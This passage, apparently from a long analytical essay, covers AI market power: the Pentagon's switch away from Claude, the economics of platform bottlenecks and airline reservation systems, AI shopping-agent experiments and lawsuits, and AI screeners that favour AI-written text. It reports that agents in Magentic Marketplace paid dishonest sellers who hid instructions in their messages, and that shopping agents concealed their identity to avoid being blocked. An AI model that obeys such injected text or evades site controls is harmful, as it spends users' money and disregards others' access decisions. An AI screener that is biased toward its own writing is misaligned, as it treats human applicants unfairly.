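The US Defense Department had months to replace Claude and far more money than most customers. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the model since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and contractors had built it into their products. One was Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that analyses intelligence and helps select targets. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, Maven used multiple prompts and workflows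 built with Claude.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. The court found that Anthropic could not enforce them technically and did not directly see how the department used the model, so its bargaining power came mainly from the department's wish to keep Claude. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. He gave it until February 27, 2026 to agree, and threatened to exclude it from defence work or compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

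After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out (WBHM, *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*). Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label that would also keep contractors from using Claude in defence work. A defence official told Axios that disentangling the model would be a "huge pain in the ass" (*Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*, 2026).

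The work took a little over seven months. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that in June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems. Contractors first had to find out where they were using Claude. TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026) reported that the Air Force's research laboratory told its contractors to search their systems and remove every Anthropic product by September 1.

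On September 10, after the six months had passed, the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he also said all the work on Maven had moved "months ago". Sources gave the BBC a different account, saying that the military was still using Claude for intelligence work in early October, including operations against Iran, according to *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026). A former official told the BBC that such systems are not "plug and play". In October, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (BBC News Mundo, 2026) reported that the department had stopped using the company's tools.

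The quality of the replacements is harder to judge than how long the switch took. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reports that Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had no operational impact. Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster. Both have reason to call the move a success, because Michael negotiated with Anthropic for the department and Palantir sells customers the ability to switch models. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes' work with Claude at home took four hours on government systems, but blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents, rather than the replacement models.

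The department could leave because several other companies wanted the business and had models good enough to take over. It had also paid for Maven, a platform on which Palantir could replace the underlying model. A customer with neither advantage might take longer or give up, although it would probably have less to move and no classified networks to deal with. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. Under the new arrangement, people who build applications on Palantir's software choose among models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

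Anthropic challenged its exclusion in two courts because the government had used two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She noted that officials were still discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model, which did not suggest they feared sabotage. In Washington, the federal appeals court refused in April to suspend the supply chain risk designation while it considered the case (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). On September 25, it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it performing some national security tasks.

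Anthropic asked the appeals court on October 13 to reconsider. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case. A win could lift the remaining designation and let contractors use Claude in defence work again, but the department would not have to take Claude back. Even Judge Lin accepted that the department may choose its own AI supplier.

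## How AI agents could control access between customers and sellers

The Defense Department could switch to another model, but a shop that wants to reach the users of a particular AI agent has to go through that agent. If a family buys everything through Meta's Muse, a grocer cannot reach that family by making a deal with OpenAI. Even with a small share of the market, Muse could be the only way to reach its users.

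Economists call it a competitive bottleneck when providers compete for users but each provider is the only way for sellers to reach its own users. *Competition in two-sided markets* (Armstrong, 2006) modelled such markets, and *Two-sided Markets, Competitive Bottlenecks and Exclusive Contracts* (Armstrong and Wright, 2007) then showed how they can arise without anyone planning them. In the 2007 model, buyers prefer one platform to another, while sellers care only about how many buyers each platform has. The platforms subsidise buyers to join and do not compete directly for sellers. Sellers end up with none of the gains from trade, even though they, unlike buyers, use several platforms.

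### Two assistants and one seller

Suppose 1,000 people shop through AI assistants, 500 using only the first and 500 using only the second. A seller earns 10 from each customer it can reach, so a listing on the first assistant is worth 500 × 10 = 5,000 to the seller. This is true whatever the second assistant charges, because the seller cannot reach those 500 people through it. Each assistant can therefore charge the seller up to 5,000, or 10 per user.

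The assistants may not keep that money. Each new user brings in 10 from the seller, so an assistant has reason to spend up to 10 to win one, perhaps through a free app or discounts. If running the service costs 6 per user, competition could push both assistants to give each user the remaining 4. Someone looking only at users would see generous offers, strong competition and no profits, and would miss that the seller kept nothing. The seller may also pass some of the cost on through higher prices, including to shoppers who never use an assistant.

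Suppose each assistant still has 500 users, but 300 of them (60%) also shop through the other one. A seller already on the second assistant gains only 200 new customers by joining the first. That listing is worth 200 × 10 = 2,000, an average of 4 for each of the first assistant's 500 users. Together, the two assistants reach 700 people, worth 7,000 to the seller. If each assistant charges 2,000, the seller joins both and keeps 3,000.

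Having a second assistant matters only if people would actually buy through it. If someone has two apps but does all their shopping in one, sellers can still reach them only through that one. If one in five users of each assistant shopped through both, in line with the report on AI apps that Chan and colleagues cited, each assistant could still charge up to 8 per user.

Customers can also reach a seller through its own website. If half of an assistant's users would go straight to the seller when the assistant did not list it, the listing is worth 5 per user even when nobody uses a second assistant. This direct route matters a great deal now because agents still bring shopping sites so few of their visitors that a well-known shop loses little by refusing to deal with them.

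### When using several platforms helps sellers

Sellers would not necessarily be better off if they, too, had to pick one platform, even though the platforms would then have to compete for them. Germany's competition authority has described the side that uses several platforms as facing "monopolistic access" to the other side's users, in a passage quoted in IPdigIT's *An introduction to the economics of platform competition part 3* (2020). But Belleflamme and Peitz found that being able to use several platforms does not always hurt the side that does so. Sometimes that side gains and the other loses, and sometimes both gain.

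Changing the example shows one way this can happen. If the seller could join only one assistant, competition between the two might lower its fee to 6 per user, and the seller would reach 500 people and keep 4 from each, or 2,000. If the seller could join both, the fee might rise to 7, but the seller would reach all 1,000 people and keep 3 from each, or 3,000. The assistants might charge no more than 7 because users would leave an assistant that listed too few shops.

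Platforms do not always charge the side that uses several of them. On personal computers, most people use one operating system, while many developers write programs for several. The makers of operating systems have generally charged developers little or nothing and earned their money from users, because an operating system without programs is hard to sell. The company behind a new AI agent might likewise charge shops little or nothing until enough of them had joined.

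### Sabre and Apollo

Airline reservation systems were a competitive bottleneck, and their owners competed with the airlines that depended on them. In the early 1970s, travel agents usually looked up flights in a printed guide and telephoned the airline to book. In 1976, United Airlines and American Airlines began putting terminals for their systems, Apollo and Sabre, on travel agents' desks. A travel agent could then see many airlines' flights on one screen and book them in seconds. By the mid-1980s, travel agents sold roughly 70% of airline tickets in the United States, and most agencies relied on a single system. Other airlines therefore had to appear in both Sabre and Apollo to reach every agency.

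Much as the theory predicts, the two owners competed hard for travel agencies, offering them cheap equipment and sometimes cash, and charged other airlines for bookings.

They also chose the order in which flights appeared. Agents booked about nine in ten flights from the first screen and about half from the first line, so a flight listed lower lost customers even if it was cheaper or left at a better time. In 1981 New York Air flew eight times a day from LaGuardia to Detroit, competing with American. After its flights moved to the bottom of Sabre's display, bookings fell sharply and it abandoned the route. American's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that preferential display was "the competitive raison d'être for having created the system".

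The Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal airline regulator, issued rules that took effect in November 1984, weeks before the board closed. A reservation system owned by an airline could no longer use an airline's identity to order flights on its main display. It had to charge every airline the same fees for the same service and offer any booking data it sold to all of them. Its contracts with travel agencies could last no longer than five years and could not forbid an agency from using a second system.

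The rules did not cap fees, though. Sabre and Apollo charged a little under $2 per flight segment, which raised fees for airlines that had negotiated lower ones. Airlines could also still manipulate the display, even though flights were ordered by neutral criteria. For example, two airlines could sell the same flight under both their names, so that it filled two lines and pushed a competitor's flight off the first screen.

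In 1988 the Transportation Department, which had taken over regulation, found that fees were still well above cost. Agencies still booked more flights on the airline that owned their system than its schedule would suggest. The department tightened the rules in 1992. Airlines later sold their stakes in the systems, and American spun off Sabre in 2000. The department let the rules expire in 2004, by which time travellers could buy tickets on airlines' websites.

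Once Sabre was independent, it had no reason to favour American's flights, but it could still charge airlines for access to the agencies that used it. It shared some of those fees with the agencies to keep them using the system. US Airways sued Sabre in 2011 over contract terms that limited the airline's ability to offer better deals elsewhere. In 2022 a jury found that Sabre had illegally monopolised the market but awarded US Airways only $1. The rule on screen order had dealt with favouritism, much as the equal-access order did at St. Louis, but it didn't limit what the owner could charge.

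### What AI agents choose to buy

Experiments so far suggest that an offer's position affects whether AI agents choose it. Position should matter less to them than to a busy human travel agent, who takes a flight near the top of the screen, because software could read every offer before choosing.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) used a mock online shop called ACES to test how AI agents choose products. The researchers asked AI models that read both images and text to buy a product, and randomly varied each product's position, price, ratings and labels to measure how much each feature affected the choice. The agents concentrated their purchases on a few products and favoured certain positions on the page, though these positions differed between models. They tended to avoid products labelled as sponsored and to pick those the shop endorsed. Sellers could win sales by having another AI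 adjust their product descriptions.

In the experiment, a new version of a model could also greatly change which products sold. A seller could lose much of its business because of an update the model provider made for an unrelated reason. This could happen without either company intending it, and the seller might never learn why.

For *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers built a market in which 100 customer agents searched among 300 business agents for services such as restaurant meals, exchanged messages with them and paid. The best models came close to the best possible result for customers when the search tool returned good matches. They did worse when it returned more businesses, because they rarely compared many of them. Every model tended to accept the first offer, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as large an advantage as having a better offer. Some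 models also sent their payments to dishonest sellers that hid instructions in their messages.

An agent that takes the first acceptable offer gives power to whoever decides which offer arrives first. That could be the agent's owner, or the search tool or marketplace the agent relies on. The size of the effect in late 2026 is uncertain because both experiments used models that companies have since replaced. The randomised method should stay useful for longer than the results. A regulator could use it to check whether an agent favours its owner's products without understanding how the model works, whereas in 1984 regulators had to write rules for the formula that ordered the screen.

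How often an agent asks before buying also affects whom sellers have to persuade. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) studies agents that can stop at recommending a product or go on to shortlist it, add it to the basket, start checkout and buy it. The agent's instructions state that the user wants the item bought and does not want to be disturbed unless truly necessary. In one design, a second, cheaper model reads only the shopper's stated concern and the product information, and makes the agent ask for confirmation if it finds too little support for buying. Each question gives the shopper a chance to choose another seller. If agents stop asking, sellers have to persuade only the agent.

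### Answers that replace visits

When an AI assistant uses a newspaper's article to answer a question, the newspaper may get neither money nor a reader, whereas a shop still gets paid when an agent buys a kettle from it.

In March 2025, the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults. When Google showed an AI summary above its results, people clicked on an ordinary link in 8% of visits to the results page, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits. The summaries probably did not cause the whole difference, because Google tends to show them for questions that a short answer can settle, and some people asking such questions would not have clicked anyway. Google disputed the study's method.

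Visits to publishers' sites from Google searches have also fallen. Chartbeat, a company that measures audiences for news sites, recorded a drop of about a third across more than 2,500 sites in the year to November 2025. This figure is also an imprecise measure of the effect of AI answers, because interest in the news changes from year to year and Google often alters its rankings for other reasons.

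A small publisher has little bargaining power. It can block Google's main crawler, the program that collects pages for search, but then it also disappears from the ordinary search links, which still bring many of its readers. Buttle hopes that more AI companies will bid for articles, but that depends on publishers having something an assistant's users would miss. A newspaper with exclusive reporting is more likely to have that than a site that explains how to remove stains.

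### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

Some sellers can keep agents out. In 2025, the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent that can shop for users. Amazon had already told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in the Amazon store. Browsers normally send websites a short text that identifies them. Perplexity chose not to use a text that would have revealed when the agent was active and let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under federal and California laws against computer hacking, and in March 2026 a judge ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of customers' Amazon accounts.

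The appeals court lifted that order on August 4. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, held that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers, because Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly and the person using the agent was the one who accessed the store. The browser runs on the user's own machine and requests pages from Amazon. The agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. The court relied for this description on EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (2026), which the digital rights group and others filed in support of Perplexity.

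The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make shoppers criminals for helping Perplexity gain access. They gave little weight to Amazon's complaint that the agent might not pick the best price or delivery option, because the harm was vague and customers had chosen to use the agent. On September 10 the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

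This was a narrow victory for agents. The court limited its decision to these facts and laws, and said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Rijo (2026) points out in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the decision concerned an agent that runs on the shopper's own machine. OpenAI's Dots run in the cloud. If an agent contacts a shop from a machine that its maker controls, a court might decide that the maker is accessing the shop.

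Amazon soon turned to its terms of service. On September 20 it began blocking Muse, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from the agent. Users saw a message saying that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" broke conditions they had agreed to. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that on September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relied on contract law. In it, Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) added that Amazon also planned to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents.

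Amazon says Muse does not identify itself, appears to store customers' login details and ignores the personal recommendations on its pages. Meta says Muse can use passwords without seeing them. Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon also has a commercial reason for caution. It earns more than $50 billion a year from advertising, much of it from sellers who pay for prominent positions in its store, and the agents in the ACES experiment tended to avoid sponsored products. Amazon also has its own shopping agents.

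### Meta's exclusion of rival assistants from WhatsApp

Meta wants its agent to have access to Amazon's store, but it shut other companies' assistants out of WhatsApp. Until January 2026, WhatsApp users could message ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke, according to Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*. These assistants used a connection that Meta provides for businesses. On October 15, 2025, Meta introduced a policy banning general-purpose AI assistants from that connection, which left only Meta AI. In March 2026, Meta let them back in for a fee.

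The European Commission opened an investigation into Meta in December 2025 and intervened before finishing it. On June 9, 2026, it gave Meta five working days to restore free access to WhatsApp on the old terms (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). Its preliminary view was that Meta was abusing a dominant position in messaging and that the fee amounted to a ban in practice.

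Meta said it would appeal. It called the order "regulatory overreach" that let OpenAI and other large companies use a paid product for free (Kelvin Chan, Associated Press, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). It also argued that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that their traffic strained its systems. The Commission rejected both arguments in the full decision (MLex, *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first.

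Meta's first argument is stronger for some rivals than for others. ChatGPT grew through its own app and website, so WhatsApp is useful to it but not essential. A start-up whose only product is a WhatsApp contact would have to persuade people to install something new if it lost access.

On December 4, 2026, Meta gave one such company, Paris-based Twin, 30 days to stop its assistant from sending ordinary replies on WhatsApp outside the European Economic Area, Türkiye and Brazil (Faisal, *Meta Gives French AI Assistant Twin 30 Days to Leave WhatsApp*, 2026). The assistant will therefore soon lose WhatsApp users in London but keep those in Lyon. Britain has since opened its own investigation, as Euronews' *UK launches investigation into Meta's AI dominance on WhatsApp* (2026) reported on December 9.

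In the simple bottleneck model, an intermediary wants as many paying sellers as possible, so the model does not predict bans like Meta's. But an intermediary with a competing product may earn more by refusing rival sellers, which economists call foreclosure. American Airlines faced the same choice with New York Air, and each New York Air passenger who switched to American was worth far more than a booking fee.

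### Who needs whom

Agents might weaken older gatekeepers by making it easier to compare offers. Suppose a seller charges $100 for a lamp in an online marketplace and pays the marketplace $15. On its own website, the seller would pay only $3 in card fees, but few shoppers would find the lamp there. If an agent checks both sites, the seller can offer the lamp for $90 on its own site, keep $87 instead of $85, and save the shopper $10. The marketplace then has to cut its fee or lose the sale. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* proposes agents that could produce this kind of result.

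The lamp example depends on three conditions that are not assured. The marketplace must let the seller charge less elsewhere. It must also let the agent see its prices, which Amazon is already refusing to let Muse do. Finally, the agent must compare offers properly, which the models in *Magentic Marketplace* often failed to do. Models may get better at this, since reading a hundred offers is not hard for software, but the first two conditions will still depend on the marketplace's terms of service.

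Even an agent that compares offers well can leave sellers dependent on its owner. In September 2025, OpenAI began letting people buy products inside ChatGPT and charged the seller a fee for each purchase. It said this would not move products higher in the results. But when several sellers offered the same product, ChatGPT took into account, among other factors, whether each seller had enabled the paid checkout. A legal duty of loyalty could forbid an agent from favouring sellers who pay, but it would not by itself lower the fee.

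Bishop (2026), in *Amazon's fight with Meta*, asks how money will change hands between agents and platforms. That probably depends on which side would lose more without an agreement. Suppose agents bring a large store 4% of its sales, and three-quarters of those customers would visit the store themselves if their agent could not. The store would then lose 1% of its sales by blocking agents. If a third of the things users ask for are easiest to get from that store, a blocked agent would serve them worse on a third of their requests. The store can therefore hold out for better terms or block agents while it develops its own.

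A small shop selling the same kettle as twenty others is in a much weaker position. If it refuses the agent's terms, the agent buys from another shop and the user never notices. These agents could therefore become gatekeepers for small sellers while the largest platforms still keep agents out.

Bargaining power could shift toward agents as more people shop through them. If agents bring in a quarter of visits to shopping sites, the top of the Autorité's range for 2030, blocking them would be expensive even for Amazon, provided those shoppers would stay with their agent and buy elsewhere. Amazon would lose little if most of them would open its app instead. No published experiment has measured how many would switch to the app, although Amazon and Meta may both be finding out from the block on Muse.

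## When people must use AI because others do

Defaults and switching costs help a company keep people who already use its product. But people who have never used AI can also come under pressure to start, because other people's use of it can put them at a disadvantage. An employer's screening software may favour AI-written applications. Criminals may use AI to find security flaws faster than people can fix them, and a competitor may use it to do the same work for less.

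People can be forced to use AI because others do, even without a default or a contract. Whether this gives any one company power depends on whether people need a particular AI model or can use any good one.

### AI that prefers AI-written text

*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, tested whether AI models choose differently when an AI has written the description. The researchers collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each wrote their own versions. The researchers then gave a model a human description and an AI description of the same item and asked it to recommend one. They presented each pair in both orders, because some models tend to pick whichever comes first.

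They also asked people to choose, without telling them who had written what. The results for GPT-4's descriptions were as follows.

| Item | Models chose the AI description | People chose the AI description |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

People chose GPT-4's descriptions less often than the models did, so better writing alone probably doesn't explain the models' preference. The gap was smaller for papers and films than for products, and it disappeared for films described by GPT-3.5. The human figures are rough because only 13 research assistants took part, six for each type of item. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, added that nobody told the models who had written each text, so they may have been responding to something other than AI authorship.

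Laurito and colleagues warn that people may have to pay for AI writing help just to get past an AI that screens products, papers or job applications. They call this a "gate tax". It may cost little, since many assistants have free versions, but it would fall on people who gain nothing else from using AI.

Studies of academic peer review suggest that the bias depends on how much of the judging people leave to AI. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that AI reviewers gave AI-written papers higher scores than human-written ones. People with graduate training then judged the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewers had most favoured the AI paper. They preferred the human paper 57% of the time and the AI paper 33%. Choosing the most lopsided pairs probably made the disagreement look larger than it usually is.

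*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) found no special preference for AI writing among AI-assisted reviewers after accounting for paper quality. The study covered over 125,000 pairs of real papers and reviews from three machine-learning conferences, using word frequencies to estimate which had AI help. Before accounting for quality, AI-assisted reviewers appeared to raise scores by 0.63 points for AI-assisted papers and 0.25 for others. The gap appeared because these reviewers were more lenient towards weak papers in general, and more of the AI-assisted papers were weak.

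### Résumés written by the model that reads them

A job applicant may want to know whether to use AI and which one to use. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, started with 2,245 human-written résumés from before AI writing tools became common. They had several models rewrite the summary at the top of each résumé, then asked a model to choose the stronger of two summaries of the same candidate.

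The larger models strongly preferred their own summaries to human ones, with a bias of 67 to 82% after the researchers adjusted for measurable differences in the writing. The bias is the difference between two probabilities, so 82% means that the model would choose its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9%. Even when people judged the human summary better, the models tended to choose their own.

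Self-preference was much weaker when both summaries came from AI. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over those of two other models by 12 to 16 percentage points, while GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's to its own. A smaller comparison using human judgments of quality found no statistically significant self-preference between models.

Xu and colleagues also simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Each time, a model chose four finalists from ten résumés, five with human summaries and five with its own. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants with human summaries. Since the simulation included no summaries written by other models, it cannot show whether the advantage came from using the employer's model or from using any AI.

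Employers can reduce this bias with little effort. Telling the models to ignore who wrote a résumé cut Llama 3.3's bias from 79% to 30%, although DeepSeek's fell only from 72% to 60%. Letting two small models vote alongside the main one reduced the bias to between 23% and 30% for all three models tested. Applicants cannot know whether an employer has done either.

### Why the choice of model could matter

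A model's preference for its own writing could create a network effect for that model. Suppose every screening model shortlists 30% of applicants who wrote their applications with the same model and 25% of everyone else. If 80% of employers screen with model A and 20% with model B, an applicant who uses A has a 29% chance of being shortlisted by a randomly chosen employer, and one who uses B has a 26% chance. Applicants then have a reason to use A even if B writes just as well.

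This effect would lead applicants to use the employers' model, but it gives employers no obvious reason to choose a model because applicants use it. So it is weaker than the effect in a telephone network. It also depends on models favoring their own writing over that of other AIs, and the evidence for that is mixed.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed data from Laurito and colleagues to test whether models prefer their own descriptions. Some models write descriptions that every model likes, and some choose AI descriptions more often, whichever model wrote them. After adjusting for both effects, models chose their own descriptions only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The analysis would almost certainly have detected a preference of 5 points but could have missed one of 2 or 3. All five models chose GPT-4's product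 descriptions 41 to 59 points more often than people did. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the data are public and others can repeat the calculation.

These models are now old. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, tested newer ones in a much larger experiment. Eleven models wrote cover letters for ten jobs, with 50 candidates per job, and nine of the models scored the letters from 1 to 10. The scores largely agreed on which models wrote the best letters, especially when the scoring models were shown only the letter. They gave higher scores to letters that were easy to read and closely matched the job advertisement.

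When the candidate's CV was included, as it would be in real hiring, DeepSeek V4 Flash gave its own letters the largest bonus, 0.22 points. But the nine scorers together rated its letters 0.10 points above average, so only about 0.12 points looks like self-preference. The same calculation leaves 0.02 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave its own letters no bonus.

Even a small difference can decide who gets an interview when candidates are close. Pagan and colleagues gave the 25 stronger candidates for each job letters from one model and the 25 weaker candidates letters from another. In the worst combination, the stronger candidates used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that people can run free on a laptop. About two of them lost their place in the top 25 because of the model, and ordinary variation in the scores displaced another two. Both small free models in the study did worse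 than all nine commercial services.

Applicants therefore have some reason to use a good commercial model, but little reason to find out which one the employer uses. The experiment included no human-written letters, so it does not show what applicants lose by not using AI.

Changes in presentation can also alter decisions unpredictably. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, rewrote résumés without changing the candidates' qualifications, for example by polishing them with AI or scrambling the layout. The best of the small open-weight models they tested changed its choice between two candidates in 30% of comparisons. Some of the new choices corrected earlier mistakes, so polishing a résumé with AI will not always help.

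### Using AI to defend against AI

People who never apply for anything may still need AI for protection. Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of advanced AI, argued in a 2026 essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence that we will increasingly need AI to defend ourselves against AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who drive.

Cotra gives four examples of people needing AI because others use it. Developers already need AI to find and repair flaws in software because attackers can use it to find the same flaws. If AI makes fraud faster and harder to detect, auditors may need AI to catch it. If AI produces highly persuasive propaganda, people may need AI to filter what they read. And if intelligent drones can find and kill anyone, police may need drones and AI surveillance to stop them. Armies would eventually depend on AI for the same reason.

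The argument is strongest for software, where attackers and defenders look for the same flaws. In the other cases, simpler defences may sometimes work. For example, a bank can delay large transfers to new recipients by a day, which slows down fraudsters no matter how clever their messages are. But delays also inconvenience honest customers, and they don't work against drones.

People who need AI for defence can still choose between companies. Cotra observes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been within a few months of each other for the past couple of years. That could change if AI greatly speeds up AI research. If research became ten times faster, a company three months ahead would have a lead worth two and a half years of progress at the old speed. Its rivals' models might be useless against its own, and in Cotra's words we might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves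 from Claude".

That requires research to speed up greatly while the leader stays ahead. If rivals speed up just as much, they reach the leader's current level in the same three months, but by then the leader has moved much further ahead. The leader might also refuse to sell its best model at all, so Cotra wants companies to be required to offer outsiders any model they use internally.

### Who could use Claude Mythos Preview

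Anthropic's decision to restrict a model in April 2026 shows what depending on one company for defence could look like. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic decided not to make the model generally available because attackers could use it too.

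The company instead chose who could use it for defence. It named 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced places for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, provided they met the company's security requirements. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

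A hospital or small software firm outside the programme could not search its own code with the model. It still benefited when partners repaired programs it used, such as a browser or the Linux operating system. By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic reported that checking and repairing them had become the main difficulty. Access to the model was therefore valuable, but an organisation also needed people who could check and repair the flaws the model found.

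Outsiders disagreed about how big an advance the model was. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, called it a step up from earlier models, with a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, said the Mythos models were a massive leap if Anthropic's claims were true, but noted that sceptics thought the company was exaggerating. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that some security experts thought the wider reaction was overblown.

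Anthropic did not keep its lead for long. By June 11, nine weeks after the announcement, sceptics quoted by Epoch AI were saying that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of security tests. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reported that both models had substantially exceeded the AI Security Institute's forecast that AI's hacking abilities would double every 4.7 months. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Later in June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in downloadable models was making it pointless to restrict access to one company's model.

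The American government also helped decide who could use Anthropic's next models. Its export restriction in June made Mythos 5 unavailable even to approved customers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company restored access to some American organisations after the government approved it. Security teams and biology researchers can now apply for the latest version, while the general public can use Claude Fable, a version with safeguards that limit risky uses. The starting price for Mythos has also fallen from $25 to $8 per million input tokens.

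For about two months, Anthropic had an unusual defensive tool and chose who could use it first. That is much less dependence than Cotra fears, because rivals were close behind. But two months could matter a great deal to an organisation attacked during that time.

### Firms and workers who compete with AI users

Ordinary competition can also push people towards AI without anyone choosing it for them. The strength of this pressure depends partly on whether AI actually lowers the cost of the work.

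The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. In Anthropic's figures from November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, up from 17.9% for the previous version.

Suppose a design studio charges $1,000 for a project that costs it $900 in staff time. It then starts trying every project with an AI agent first, and spends $120 each time to run the agent and check the result. If the agent succeeds 41% of the time and staff do the other projects from scratch, the average cost falls to about $650, and the studio earns about $350 per project instead of $100.

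Its competitors are no worse off until prices fall. If most studios use agents and competition brings the price down to $750, they each earn $100 again, and customers get most of the benefit. A studio that refuses AI now loses $150 on each project. It has to adopt AI or find customers who will pay more for human work.

The saving disappears if running the agent and checking its work cost more than about $370 a project. The index does not measure the cost of checking, so a score of 41% does not by itself show how much more productive a firm would become. Results also differ across studies of particular jobs. Xu and colleagues cite a field study by Brynjolfsson and others in which an AI assistant made customer support staff more productive, by amounts that depended on their experience and skill. In Anthropic's experiment, developers learning a new programming library were not clearly faster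 with AI.

People can feel pressure to use AI even when it makes nobody more productive. Polishing a cover letter with AI may move one applicant ahead of another, but it does not create another job. Once most applicants do it, they are roughly back where they started relative to each other, and anyone who writes without AI is at a disadvantage.

Employers can lose as well, because a carefully written letter used to show that the applicant was able and interested. Pagan and colleagues describe research by Galdin and Silbert on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for work. AI made written applications so much less informative that employers hired the most able workers 19% less often. Wiles and Horton found that giving AI to both employers and applicants increased the number of applications without producing better matches. Each applicant may still be right to use AI, since one person's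 refusal would not make employers trust letters again.

### From needing AI to needing one provider

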